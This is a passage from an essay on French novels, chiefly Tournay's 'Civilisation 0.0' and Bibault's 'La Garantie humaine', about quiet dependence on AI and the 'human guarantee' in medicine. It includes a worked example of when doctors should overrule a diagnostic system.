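Virginie Tournay's "Civilisation 0.0" (2019) is the best counterexample among the French novels to the idea that fiction is bad at depicting quiet dependence. Tournay is a political scientist at the CNRS, the national research centre, and has served on official scientific committees. Her story begins in 2062, when an AI named Li-La monitors and regulates the behaviour of all humanity. Tournay and Chaudet discuss the novel in a 2025 interview, *J’ai voulu pointer des contradictions morales en faisant parler les corps*.

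People in this world carry a chip, the e-Guthrie, that doctors introduced for medical purposes. Its use then spreads to the rest of daily life. It records each citizen's energy use so that the authorities can share out electricity fairly during shortages, keeps people safe in transport and measures their exposure to pollution. Most people easily follow the advice of their connected devices, live longer in better health and feel freer than before. Those who refuse the chip, or tamper with it, die earlier. The youngest adults, who have had it from birth, cannot imagine freedom without being traceable.

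Tournay told Chaudet that these people's sense of freedom comes from a real improvement in their lives, and she did not want readers to dismiss them as dupes. She asked whether someone newly diagnosed with cancer would refuse a free chip that continuously adjusted their treatment, if the technology giant offering it required them to wear a sponsor's trainers in return.

Tournay's characters accept the chip through a series of sensible decisions, whereas Gruson's officials call in S.A.R.R.A. because they are in trouble. Gruson's readers can therefore tell themselves that calmer people would have managed without it. A panel that looks for errors in a system's outputs would struggle with Tournay's case, because the chip's outputs are mostly good. The problem, if there is one, is that people can no longer do without the chip.

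Yet even in Tournay's novel, the digital infrastructure collapses, and society falls into barbarism within a fortnight. The community that had renounced digital technology is no refuge, because its leaders lie to its members and oppress them. Tournay says the novel doesn't criticise technology as such, but it uses a catastrophe to show how dependent everyone had become, which suggests that novelists find it hard to do without one. Comedy may be another way round the problem. Le Quotidien du Médecin reviewed a doctor's satire in which an inventor, Dr Durandall, has a heart attack the day before a lecture and needs his friends to get him through a health system that thoughtless use of AI has made Kafkaesque.

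### An objection in the title

The most direct challenge to Gruson came in 2026 from another novelist, Jean-Emmanuel Bibault, an oncologist and specialist in medical AI. His first novel, "La Garantie humaine", imagines a society under AI control. A What's Up Doc article published on 29 October 2026 quotes him in its headline, *La garantie humaine n'est pas la solution* ("The human guarantee is not the solution"). Gruson had earlier told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the EU's AI Act was a major advance because it recognised the principle of a human guarantee.

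The disagreement between the two books also matters for public debate. According to ERE Occitanie, a regional forum for ethical reflection, the CCNE has put AI in health on the programme of a new États généraux, to be held before the next revision of the bioethics law. Participants could reject the human guarantee for nearly opposite reasons.

Readers might think that people supervise machines too weakly, a problem a panel can partly correct by checking the doctors as well as the software. Or they might think that people would interfere too much. Suppose a system gets 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a doctor gets 85% right, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the system is right about 77% of the time. A doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 95% to 85%.

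A panel could also discover this by comparing overruled outputs with what later happened to the patients. It would then have to advise doctors to overrule the system less often, so human supervision would become a reason to delegate more. Gruson could reply that people had still made that choice and could reverse it. That holds as long as the panel's members can judge the files for themselves. If they come to rely on an AI system to flag files that look wrong, they are in much the same position as the doctors they supervise.
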